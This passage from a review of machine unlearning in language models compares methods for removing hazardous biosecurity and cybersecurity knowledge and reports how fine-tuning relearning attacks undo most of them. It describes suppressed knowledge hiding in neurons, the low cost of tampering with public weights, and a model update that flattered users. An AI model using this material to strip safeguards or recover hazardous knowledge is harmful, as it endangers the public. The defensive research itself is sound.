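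| Method | MMLU | Hazardous questions: unlearned | 20 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| With SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| With randomised smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| With curvature penalty | 43 | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 |
| With slope penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| With weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |

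SAM gave the best protection, but the model still regained about three quarters of its lost accuracy after just one pass over 60 texts. SAM also did better than plain NPO when the retraining texts were news stories, school mathematics or film reviews.

Unlearning with NPO greatly reduced the model's competence, though SAM caused little of the loss. The original Zephyr scores about 58 on MMLU, so the model with SAM lost about half of its margin over guessing, and the model with plain NPO lost nearly as much. RMU kept its MMLU score at 57 but was less robust, even with SAM. Fan and colleagues suggest that RMU is less robust because it changes only three layers, while retraining can change all of them.

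The simulated attack is also very weak. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01. Spread evenly over 7 billion weights, that moves each one by about 0.00000012. The first step of ordinary fine-tuning with Adam, a standard optimiser, moves most weights by about the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 it moves them about 80 times as far. Raising $\rho$ to 0.1 did not solve the problem, because the simulated changes then interfered with the forgetting.

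SAM did much worse in a harder test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, added it to NPO on Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters), retrained the model on four fifths of the target questions for 100 passes, and tested it on the rest. Retraining reversed almost all the forgetting on both subjects, with or without SAM. On biosecurity, accuracy returned to 61.9 per cent with SAM and 66.7 without it, compared with 64.0 for the original model. On cybersecurity, it returned to 57.7 per cent with SAM and 57.1 without it, compared with 57.6 for the original.

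Tian and Zhou's *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* also trains against disturbances, but applies them to activations instead of weights. The method first freezes the model and uses the forget texts to learn a set of scaling factors for each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). It treats the heads with the largest factors as the most important for the unwanted knowledge. Training then alternates between updating the weights with RMU and updating small disturbances at those heads, which pull the model's predictions back towards the original ones, so RMU has to work despite the disturbances.

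On Zephyr-7B, the method mostly delayed recovery rather than preventing it. After retraining on 10 forget texts, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 33 per cent, compared with 48 for plain RMU. After 50 texts it was 58, compared with 64. When the retraining data came from Wikipedia, the new method had no advantage, since both models stayed near 32 per cent even after 500 samples. Tian and Zhou give no scores for general competence, so the method's effect on it is unknown.

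### Directions that retraining restores slowly

Xiao and colleagues also tried to find out why forgetting is so easy to reverse. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and calculated their principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The first few, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and the remaining thousands are called minor components.

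For each component $v_k$, they measured how much of the change caused by unlearning disappeared in retraining:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

Here $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations of the original, unlearned and retrained models. If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along one component and retraining moves it back to 9, the recovery is 7/8. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

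A simplified model of training gives the same picture. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along a component, $T$ the number of retraining steps and $c$ a constant, then

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}.$$

If retraining restores 90 per cent of a dominant component in 10 steps, a component with a hundredth of the variance would recover about 2 per cent in that time and would need 1,000 steps to reach 90 per cent. The formula assumes that the network behaves almost linearly and that the retraining texts vary in the same directions as the forget set.

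Minor component unlearning, or MCU, uses this difference. Before computing the forget loss, it deletes the average activation's direction and the leading components, leaving

$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k.$$

The forget loss then acts mainly on the minor components. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking trains the outputs of feed-forward layers to be perpendicular to their original values. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) removes the most widely shared directions from each weight update before applying it.

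The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B from the same 100-pass retraining test. Accuracy here is the average probability of the correct option, in per cent.

| Method | Cyber: MMLU | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: retrained | Bio: MMLU | Bio: unlearned | Bio: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
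| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 64.9 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The last three rows combine high competence with slow recovery, which neither SAM on NPO nor RMU achieved. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking lowered accuracy after retraining by 1 to 4 points, while adding CIR lowered it by 19 to 29. This result still fits the dominant-components explanation, because CIR also avoids widely shared directions.

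Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent, but on cybersecurity, SAM with CIR did better than MCU with CIR. These small differences may mean little, because the two sets contain only 203 and 144 questions, and a fifth of each is about 41 and 29. The difference between the methods with and without CIR is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

They also ran an attack they consider strictly stronger, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. After this attack, the model unlearned with the best method scored 28.7 per cent on cybersecurity and 28.0 on biosecurity. These scores are close to those after ordinary retraining, and the attack was no more effective overall against this method. It is also unrealistic, since someone who has the original model has no need to recover knowledge from the unlearned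 one.

A more serious doubt is that the retraining test can miss facts hidden in separate parts of the network. MCU deliberately moves changes into directions that Xiao and colleagues describe as specific to individual samples. Its low scores could therefore mean either that the facts are gone or that they are still there but each has to be restored separately.

### Deleting directions from the activations

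Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, found that further unlearning could partly undo earlier unlearning. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) forget school biology, and its accuracy on biology questions fell from 64.0 to 36.3 per cent. Biology accuracy rose to 41.1 per cent after they made the model forget chemistry, and to 44.7 per cent after they then made it forget physics, because the updates for the different subjects pulled many layers in opposing directions.

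Their method, MRP, inserts a projection after selected feed-forward layers:

$$P = I - Q^{\top}Q.$$

The rows of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and $P$ deletes the part of the activation that lies along them. To choose starting directions, Wu and colleagues collect activations from 200 forget questions and 200 retain questions. They remove the part of the forget activations that lies in the directions used by the retain activations, then take the leading principal components of what is left. Training adjusts these directions to make forget answers less likely and retain answers more likely. Each new subject adds two directions. Projecting an activation a second time cannot restore what the first projection deleted.

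After MRP was applied to four subjects in turn, the model's accuracy on the forgotten material was 30 per cent, about the level of guessing. Wu and colleagues score each method by the share of its above-guessing accuracy that the model keeps on retained subjects, minus the share it keeps on forgotten ones, so a perfect score is 1. After the fourth subject, MRP scored 0.91 and the best rival 0.79. NPO fell from 0.98 after the first subject to 0.17 after the fourth. The retained subjects were language and social science, so these scores cover much less than MMLU does.

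For the retraining test, Wu and colleagues made the model forget questions on how genes produce traits, then trained it on questions about heredity and biological classification. After five passes, accuracy on the forgotten topic was 38.3 per cent with MRP, close to the 35 per cent expected from guessing, and about 50 per cent with most other methods.

This is a fairly mild test, because the retraining data never included the forgotten topic. The other methods' scores are also hard to interpret, because lessons on heredity may teach a model something about genes and traits, and the test included no comparison with a model never trained on the topic. Part of MRP's advantage may come from its projection blocking new learning as well as old knowledge.

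The projection is irreversible only for the activations that pass through it. MRP trains about 100,000 parameters and leaves the model's billions of original weights unchanged, so the forgetting lasts only while the projection stays in place. Ren and colleagues raised the same objection to unlearning with LoRA. This experiment does not test that weakness because it retrains the model with the projection still in place.

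### Neurons that learn to hide an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for signs of hiding in individual neurons. For a neuron with activation $h_i$, they estimate its influence on the answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

A positive value means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means it suppresses the answer. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences should shrink. In 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, most methods instead left much of the positive influence in place and strengthened the negative influence. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible for this suppression "spurious unlearning neurons". The answer can return if later training disrupts these neurons.

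SSIUU adds a penalty to gradient difference. At every step, it penalises changes in the influence of neurons whose influence is negative, so the model has to forget mainly by weakening the neurons that support the answer.

They tested it with FaithUn, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about celebrities, on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. They retrained the unlearned models on either part of the forget set or 1,000 ordinary instructions, then tested them on forgotten questions that were not in the retraining data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

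| Model and method | Retained facts | General tests | After 10% of forget set | After 30% of forget set | After ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 89.2 | 57.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama, gradient difference | 81.0 | 55.8 | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Llama, NPO | 77.6 | 59.5 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Llama, SSIUU | 84.7 | 56.3 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, original | 74.8 | 55.5 | – | – | – |
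| Qwen, gradient difference | 62.1 | 57.9 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, NPO | 72.6 | 56.7 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen, SSIUU | 75.9 | 60.0 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

SSIUU reduced competence only slightly and had the lowest recovery in every column. But each question has three options, and Yang and colleagues tested only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so a model that had lost the facts and guessed again would score about 33 per cent. Scores well above that, such as gradient difference's 48.1 and 54.8, reveal hidden knowledge, while scores far below it show mainly that a model repeats its earlier wrong answers. SSIUU's lower score than NPO's on the Llama model is therefore not evidence of better removal.

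Measurements inside the model support SSIUU more strongly. Yang and colleagues converted the activations of each layer into word probabilities and checked whether the right answer ranked above one random wrong answer, which would happen about 50 per cent of the time by chance. After gradient difference, it happened only about 20 per cent of the time in some later layers, so the model was still using information about which answer was right to rank it lower. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50 per cent.

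SSIUU was also tested on TOFU's 1 per cent task with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After retraining on 30 per cent of the forget set, ROUGE-L on the rest of the set was 0.38 with SSIUU and 0.52 with gradient difference. In other TOFU experiments, models that had never seen the forgotten authors scored around 0.4, so SSIUU's result is consistent with no recovery. After retraining on ordinary instructions, both methods scored 0.21. The forget set has only 40 questions, so this evidence is weak.

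### Copying the behaviour into new weights

All these methods start from weights that once held the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters even when a model's behaviour is perfect. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, which served as the retrained reference for forgetting Korean.

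Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's predictions on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. They trained a third model, with random starting weights, to match the same predictions. Judging by their outputs, both models had forgotten Korean almost perfectly. But when they were retrained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the one with random starting weights, which took about as long as the reference model. The same thing happened in a second experiment on forgetting multiplication and division.

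The bilingual model was therefore not equivalent to one that had never learned Korean, even though their outputs matched. Its weights gave it a head start in relearning Korean that no test of its answers would have revealed. The experiment also includes a control that many relearning tests lack, a model that never knew Korean, which shows how quickly the language can be learned from scratch.

A developer usually has no model trained on filtered data to copy, so Lee and colleagues first unlearned the material with an ordinary method, such as gradient difference or RMU. They then trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned one, a process called distillation. The new model learns what the unlearned model still shows in its outputs, but mostly doesn't learn the knowledge that was only suppressed. In some cases, it relearned the forgotten skill almost as slowly as a model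 trained on filtered data.

The distilled copy also inherits the faults of the model it imitates. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left accuracy at 62 per cent on addition and subtraction and at 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division. MaxEnt, which trains the model towards evenly spread predictions on the forget set, left accuracy at 80 per cent on addition and subtraction and at 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division. Distillation after RMU gave weaker protection than distillation after MaxEnt.

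Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0$, nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the model starts again from random weights. In between, more damage gave more resistance to relearning but required more repair.

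At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. If results from models with 100 million parameters carry over, UNDO would cost about 3,500 to 4,600 dollars for the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose training would cost a little under 6,000 dollars. Methods that adjust a finished model need only a short training run. UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

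Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with SAM and RepNoise on the small models, retraining each for up to 500 steps on the forget set. SAM and RepNoise resisted relearning at first but deteriorated considerably as the retraining continued. For SAM, this was again a harder test than its original evaluation, which used only 20 to 60 texts.

The evidence from a larger model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) and WMDP, Lee and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, which reduces every weight by a quarter. They repaired the model with text equal to 0.015 per cent of its original pretraining data. Across seven kinds of retraining, UNDO made forgetting with RMU and MaxEnt more durable, but MMLU scores were 4.88 per cent lower on average. Other methods reached a similar balance of robustness and competence. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair. The setting that matched filtered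 data at 100 million parameters has not been tested at this size.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, since the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than the few dozen texts that undid NPO with SAM. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities and report that filtering outlasted existing methods for models that are already trained by more than a factor of ten. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it.

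Filtering has to happen before pretraining, and it depends on correct labels. Researchers working with Anthropic proposed selective gradient masking in 2025 to make labelling errors less damaging. During pretraining, text labelled with the unwanted subject updates only a reserved part of the weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, the method balanced forgetting and competence better than filtering did when some labels were wrong. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after RMU.

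RMU is a weak baseline, since it was among the easier methods to reverse in Xiao and colleagues' tests. The masked model is also far smaller than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on which most of the methods that need less computation have failed. At that larger scale, only filtering has withstood retraining on hundreds of millions of tokens, and a developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data would have to train a new one from scratch to use it.

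## What the tests mean for removing hazardous knowledge

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but unusual prompts or a little further training can get past the refusals. The safety argument for unlearning is that an attacker who got past them would gain nothing if the developer had removed the knowledge itself. This helps only if the knowledge stays out of reach under the conditions in which people will use the model. In the evidence that Sree Shankar and colleagues review, unlearned models were not meaningfully more robust than models trained to refuse. The argument may still be sound, but current methods don't reliably remove the knowledge.

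### Hosted models and public weights

A company that offers a model as a service keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can screen questions and answers, watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

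OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it made the model's weights public that August. People were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month, and anyone with a copy can switch off the filters around it, train it further and pass it on. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't add protections or revoke access after release.

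Unlearning is one of several protections available for a hosted model, but one of the few that users can't switch off when a model's weights are public. Public weights are the harder case and also the usual one, since nearly all the models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in the published tests have them. Which tests are relevant depends on what people can do with the model.

| How people get the model | What they can do | Tests that matter most |
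|---|---|---|
| Service that only answers questions | Rephrase, translate or repeat a question, or continue the conversation | Indirect and multi-step questions, other languages, repeated sampling, conversations |
| Service with search or other tools | Also bring in missing information | Tests of agents, and of models given the relevant text |
| Service that accepts customers' training data | Also train the model further | Retraining on some facts and testing others, retraining on harmless text |
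| Public weights | Also inspect, compress or alter the model, and remove added components | All of the above, plus quantisation and measurements of activations |

Some of these tests matter even if nobody means any harm, because many people quantise small models just to run them on a laptop, and others fine-tune them for ordinary purposes.

### How much forgetting is enough

Sree Shankar and colleagues argue that how thoroughly a model must forget depends on the threat. They accept suppression for copyrighted text in a hosted model, but for hazardous knowledge they require a model equivalent to one that never saw the material, because attackers may have full access to the weights.

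Deeb and Roger, whose retraining test recovered most of the pretrained facts they looked for, concede that making knowledge hard to reach may be enough in some settings. The clearest case is a hosted model, because its developer can limit how often someone tries to extract the knowledge and can respond to suspicious behaviour.

Casper and colleagues go further and argue that once a model's weights are public, safeguards can only make tampering more burdensome, because enough data and training can undo every known protection. So far, they have not made it very burdensome. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other groups have tested such defences, the best have held for only several hundred training steps. Even several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training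 data might be the main obstacle, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle it is.

Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights is not permanent protection either. Filtering the pretraining data comes closest, but a model can still learn a subject it has never seen. O'Brien (2026), lead author of the filtering paper *Deep Ignorance* (2025), wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for a model with public weights, because attackers can train the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. O'Brien worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

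### When removing the facts is not enough

A third position is that even perfect removal would have limited value. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model that has forgotten how a known cyberattack works may be able to reconstruct it from ordinary programming concepts. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove those concepts too, which would leave the model of little use to programmers.

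Barez and colleagues also point out that the same knowledge can be harmful or beneficial. A description of a software flaw helps an attacker exploit it and a security engineer repair it. Whether the description does harm depends on who is asking and why, but deleting it from the weights takes it away from both. Deletion may also make the model less safe, since a model that knows nothing about a type of flaw may fail to notice it in code. They conclude that unlearning can be only one part of a wider safety framework, and that it is better suited to deleting particular records than to controlling capabilities.

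This argument is mainly conceptual, and some of its more alarming predictions have little evidence behind them. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model made to forget one dangerous chemical process might arrive at another that is harder to detect, but they report no experiment in which this happened. Work on filtering offers some indirect support. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to give lasting protection, while filtering out a narrow topic does not. This could be because models can fill small gaps from related material, but it could also be because a narrow filter misses more of the relevant text.

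How much a model can reconstruct also depends on how well it reasons. A model with 3 billion parameters may be unable to work out a procedure that a much larger one could derive from textbook chemistry. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable. If so, tests on small models will tend to understate how much larger ones can reconstruct.

A model may not need to reconstruct information it can look up. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use relevant text in the prompt. Adding an unlearning-type defence reduced this, but the defence failed when the testers also retrained the model. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so missing knowledge might still handicap a model with a search tool. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

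In 2025, O'Brien argued that such a model would add little to the danger, since anyone with the same search tool could do the searching themselves. By autumn 2026, O'Brien had changed position because models could by then carry out long tasks, and so could greatly help even a skilled user.

### Models used as agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, writing out its reasoning, calling tools such as a database and reading the results until it gives an answer. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in agents using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, which is slightly above the range of small models. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and chose 1,000 of them as the forget set.

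In each experiment, the details to be forgotten were in only one place: the weights, the prompt, a collection of searchable passages or a database. Yu and colleagues then checked six kinds of text that the agent produces or receives, including its reasoning, the tools' results, the final answer and a summary that they requested afterwards. The leak rate over $N$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\max_{c} L_c(q),$$

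where $L_c(q)$ is 1 if text of kind $c$ contains the detail that question $q$ asks about, and 0 otherwise. One appearance anywhere therefore counts as a leak. The table shows the rates for the Llama model before any unlearning.

| Where the details are | Final answer only | All six kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.152 | 0.682 |
| Prompt | 0.192 | 0.223 |
| Searchable passages | 0.203 | 0.602 |
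| Database | 0.832 | 0.855 |

Almost all the extra leakage came from the summary when the details were in the weights, but it came from the tool traffic, mostly the search results, when the details were in searchable passages. Changing the weights can't prevent leaks through the tool traffic, because the search tool returns the passage regardless of what the model has forgotten. How much these leaks matter depends on who can see the tool's results.

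Tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE correctly found no memorised details in the weights when the details were in the prompt, the passages or the database. But the Llama agent still revealed the details in 22 to 86 per cent of cases, so a clean result for the weights doesn't make the whole system safe. Filtering the agent's output can also mislead. When the details were in the database, one filter cut leaks in the final answer from 83.2 to 46.3 per cent, but the overall leak rate stayed at about 86 per cent because the details still appeared in the tool's results.

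Yu and colleagues also applied 20 published methods to details stored in the weights. Their score multiplies three factors:

$$(1-\text{leakage})\times(1-\text{change on retained people})\times(1-\text{added agent failures}).$$

If leakage is 0.10, the leak rate for retained people changes by 0.05 and the agent fails on an extra 20 per cent of questions, the score is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.68. Because the factors are multiplied, a method that prevents leaks by making the agent useless gets a low score.

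None of the 20 methods was shown to remove the details. In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, the agent failed on at least half of the questions, usually because it no longer followed the required format. The best method was FLAT, a form of refusal training, for Llama (0.763), RMU for Mistral (0.726), and LoKU, which trains only LoRA matrices, for Qwen (0.743). With FLAT, the Llama agent never revealed a detail in full, but the Mistral agent failed on every question. A developer therefore can't choose a method based on results from a different model.

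Many of these breakdowns may have little to do with forgetting. As a control, Yu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter only on questions and answers about other people. The Llama agent then halted with a format error on 92.8 per cent of questions, although it had unlearned nothing. Ordinary question-and-answer training, which many unlearning methods use, can evidently break an agent. Yu and colleagues also gave most methods the same training budget, and ten of their versions differ from the original code, so a low score doesn't show that a method fails under its best settings.

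Only one approach outside the 20 reached selective forgetting by their criteria. It scrambles the person's name before the question reaches the model, and it scored 0.911 on Mistral and 0.920 on Qwen. The tests identified the forget-set questions for the software, but a real system would have to identify them itself and could make mistakes. The details also stay in the weights, so the approach can protect a hosted model but not one people can download.

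*K-Bench* uses invented personal details that the models learned in fine-tuning, so its leak rates provide little evidence about hazardous knowledge from pretraining. But in both cases, the whole system needs to be tested. A hazardous capability might also involve combining clues from several steps, which the leak rate would miss because it only counts a complete detail found in one place.

### What multiple-choice questions can establish

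Most evidence on hazardous knowledge in small models comes from the WMDP benchmark. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the filtering experiments, describes WMDP's biosecurity questions as a test of prerequisite knowledge. The test is useful only if a model that lacks the prerequisites also lacks the dangerous knowledge, and if a method that removes the prerequisites would also remove the dangerous knowledge. WMDP can't be used to check either assumption because it doesn't contain the dangerous material.

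Even as a test of the prerequisites, a score near chance leaves room for a good deal of knowledge. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

On the 1,273 biosecurity questions, guessing would usually score between about 22.6 and 27.4 per cent. A score of 27 per cent is within that range, but a model that knows about 34 of the answers and guesses the rest would also be expected to score 27 per cent. The score also weights every question equally, although a few facts may matter far more to an attacker than the rest.

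Multiple-choice questions can sometimes detect knowledge that written answers miss. Yu and colleagues wrote four-option questions about their invented people for the Llama model. NPO reduced the model's recall score on written answers from 0.78 to 0.52, and training the model to say "I don't know" reduced it to 0.57. Both resulting models still chose the right option 95 per cent of the time, so they still held most of the details. In the agent test, the model trained to say "I don't know" leaked very little, but only because the agent failed on 98 per cent of questions.

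The retrained reference, which was never trained on data about these people, chose the right option 11 per cent of the time, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It may have picked wrong options because they resembled details it had learned about the retained people. So a model without the knowledge won't always score 25 per cent. WMDP has no retrained reference, so researchers can't check what such a model would score on it.

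A high score is good evidence that knowledge remains, but it doesn't measure whether the model could help someone carry out a long, practical task, where planning and correcting mistakes matter as much as facts.

### What developers report doing

Developers of models with public weights report filtering their training data more often than they report any protection against later tampering. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents of ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different organisation, as of October 2025. Six mention selecting training data for safety. The documents for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 cover it in one to three sentences, those for gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4 in a paragraph, and those for Granite 3.3 in a section. Some of these passages concern later training stages, not the filtering of pretraining data.

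None of the ten mentions training the model to resist tampering, the category in which Casper and colleagues discuss unlearning. Only the gpt-oss documents report tests of what the model could do after someone altered it. The survey covers only what companies disclose, so a developer may have used a method without writing about it.

The gpt-oss models, at about 21 and 117 billion parameters, are far larger than those in most unlearning research, but they are the only one of the ten cases where the developer reports both filtering for safety and testing an altered model. OpenAI removed harmful material, especially on biosecurity, from the pretraining data with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and later trained the models to refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where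 filtering was ineffective, and suggest that the details of how a developer filters may matter a great deal.

OpenAI relied on testing as well as filtering when it decided to release the models. Its staff fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. They also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing public model came close to the altered model's results. This approach addresses safety more directly than a test of forgetting does, because it measures what an attacker could achieve with the model, whether or not the knowledge is absent. But the results apply only to the methods that OpenAI's staff tried, and better ones may appear after the weights are public.

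In a 2025 post on filtering pretraining data, Anthropic says one reason not to rely on unlearning is that existing methods can struggle to remove harmful content fully without damaging other abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on public weights, calls unlearning an important frontier, but early-stage and technically demanding.

Filtering remained the more visible choice in 2026. In the autumn, O'Brien wrote that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had said it filtered its data, but O'Brien thought the results on the company's own tests looked weak. More broadly, O'Brien complained that developers were only beginning to invest in filtering, the simplest protection, and had neglected research into anything stronger.
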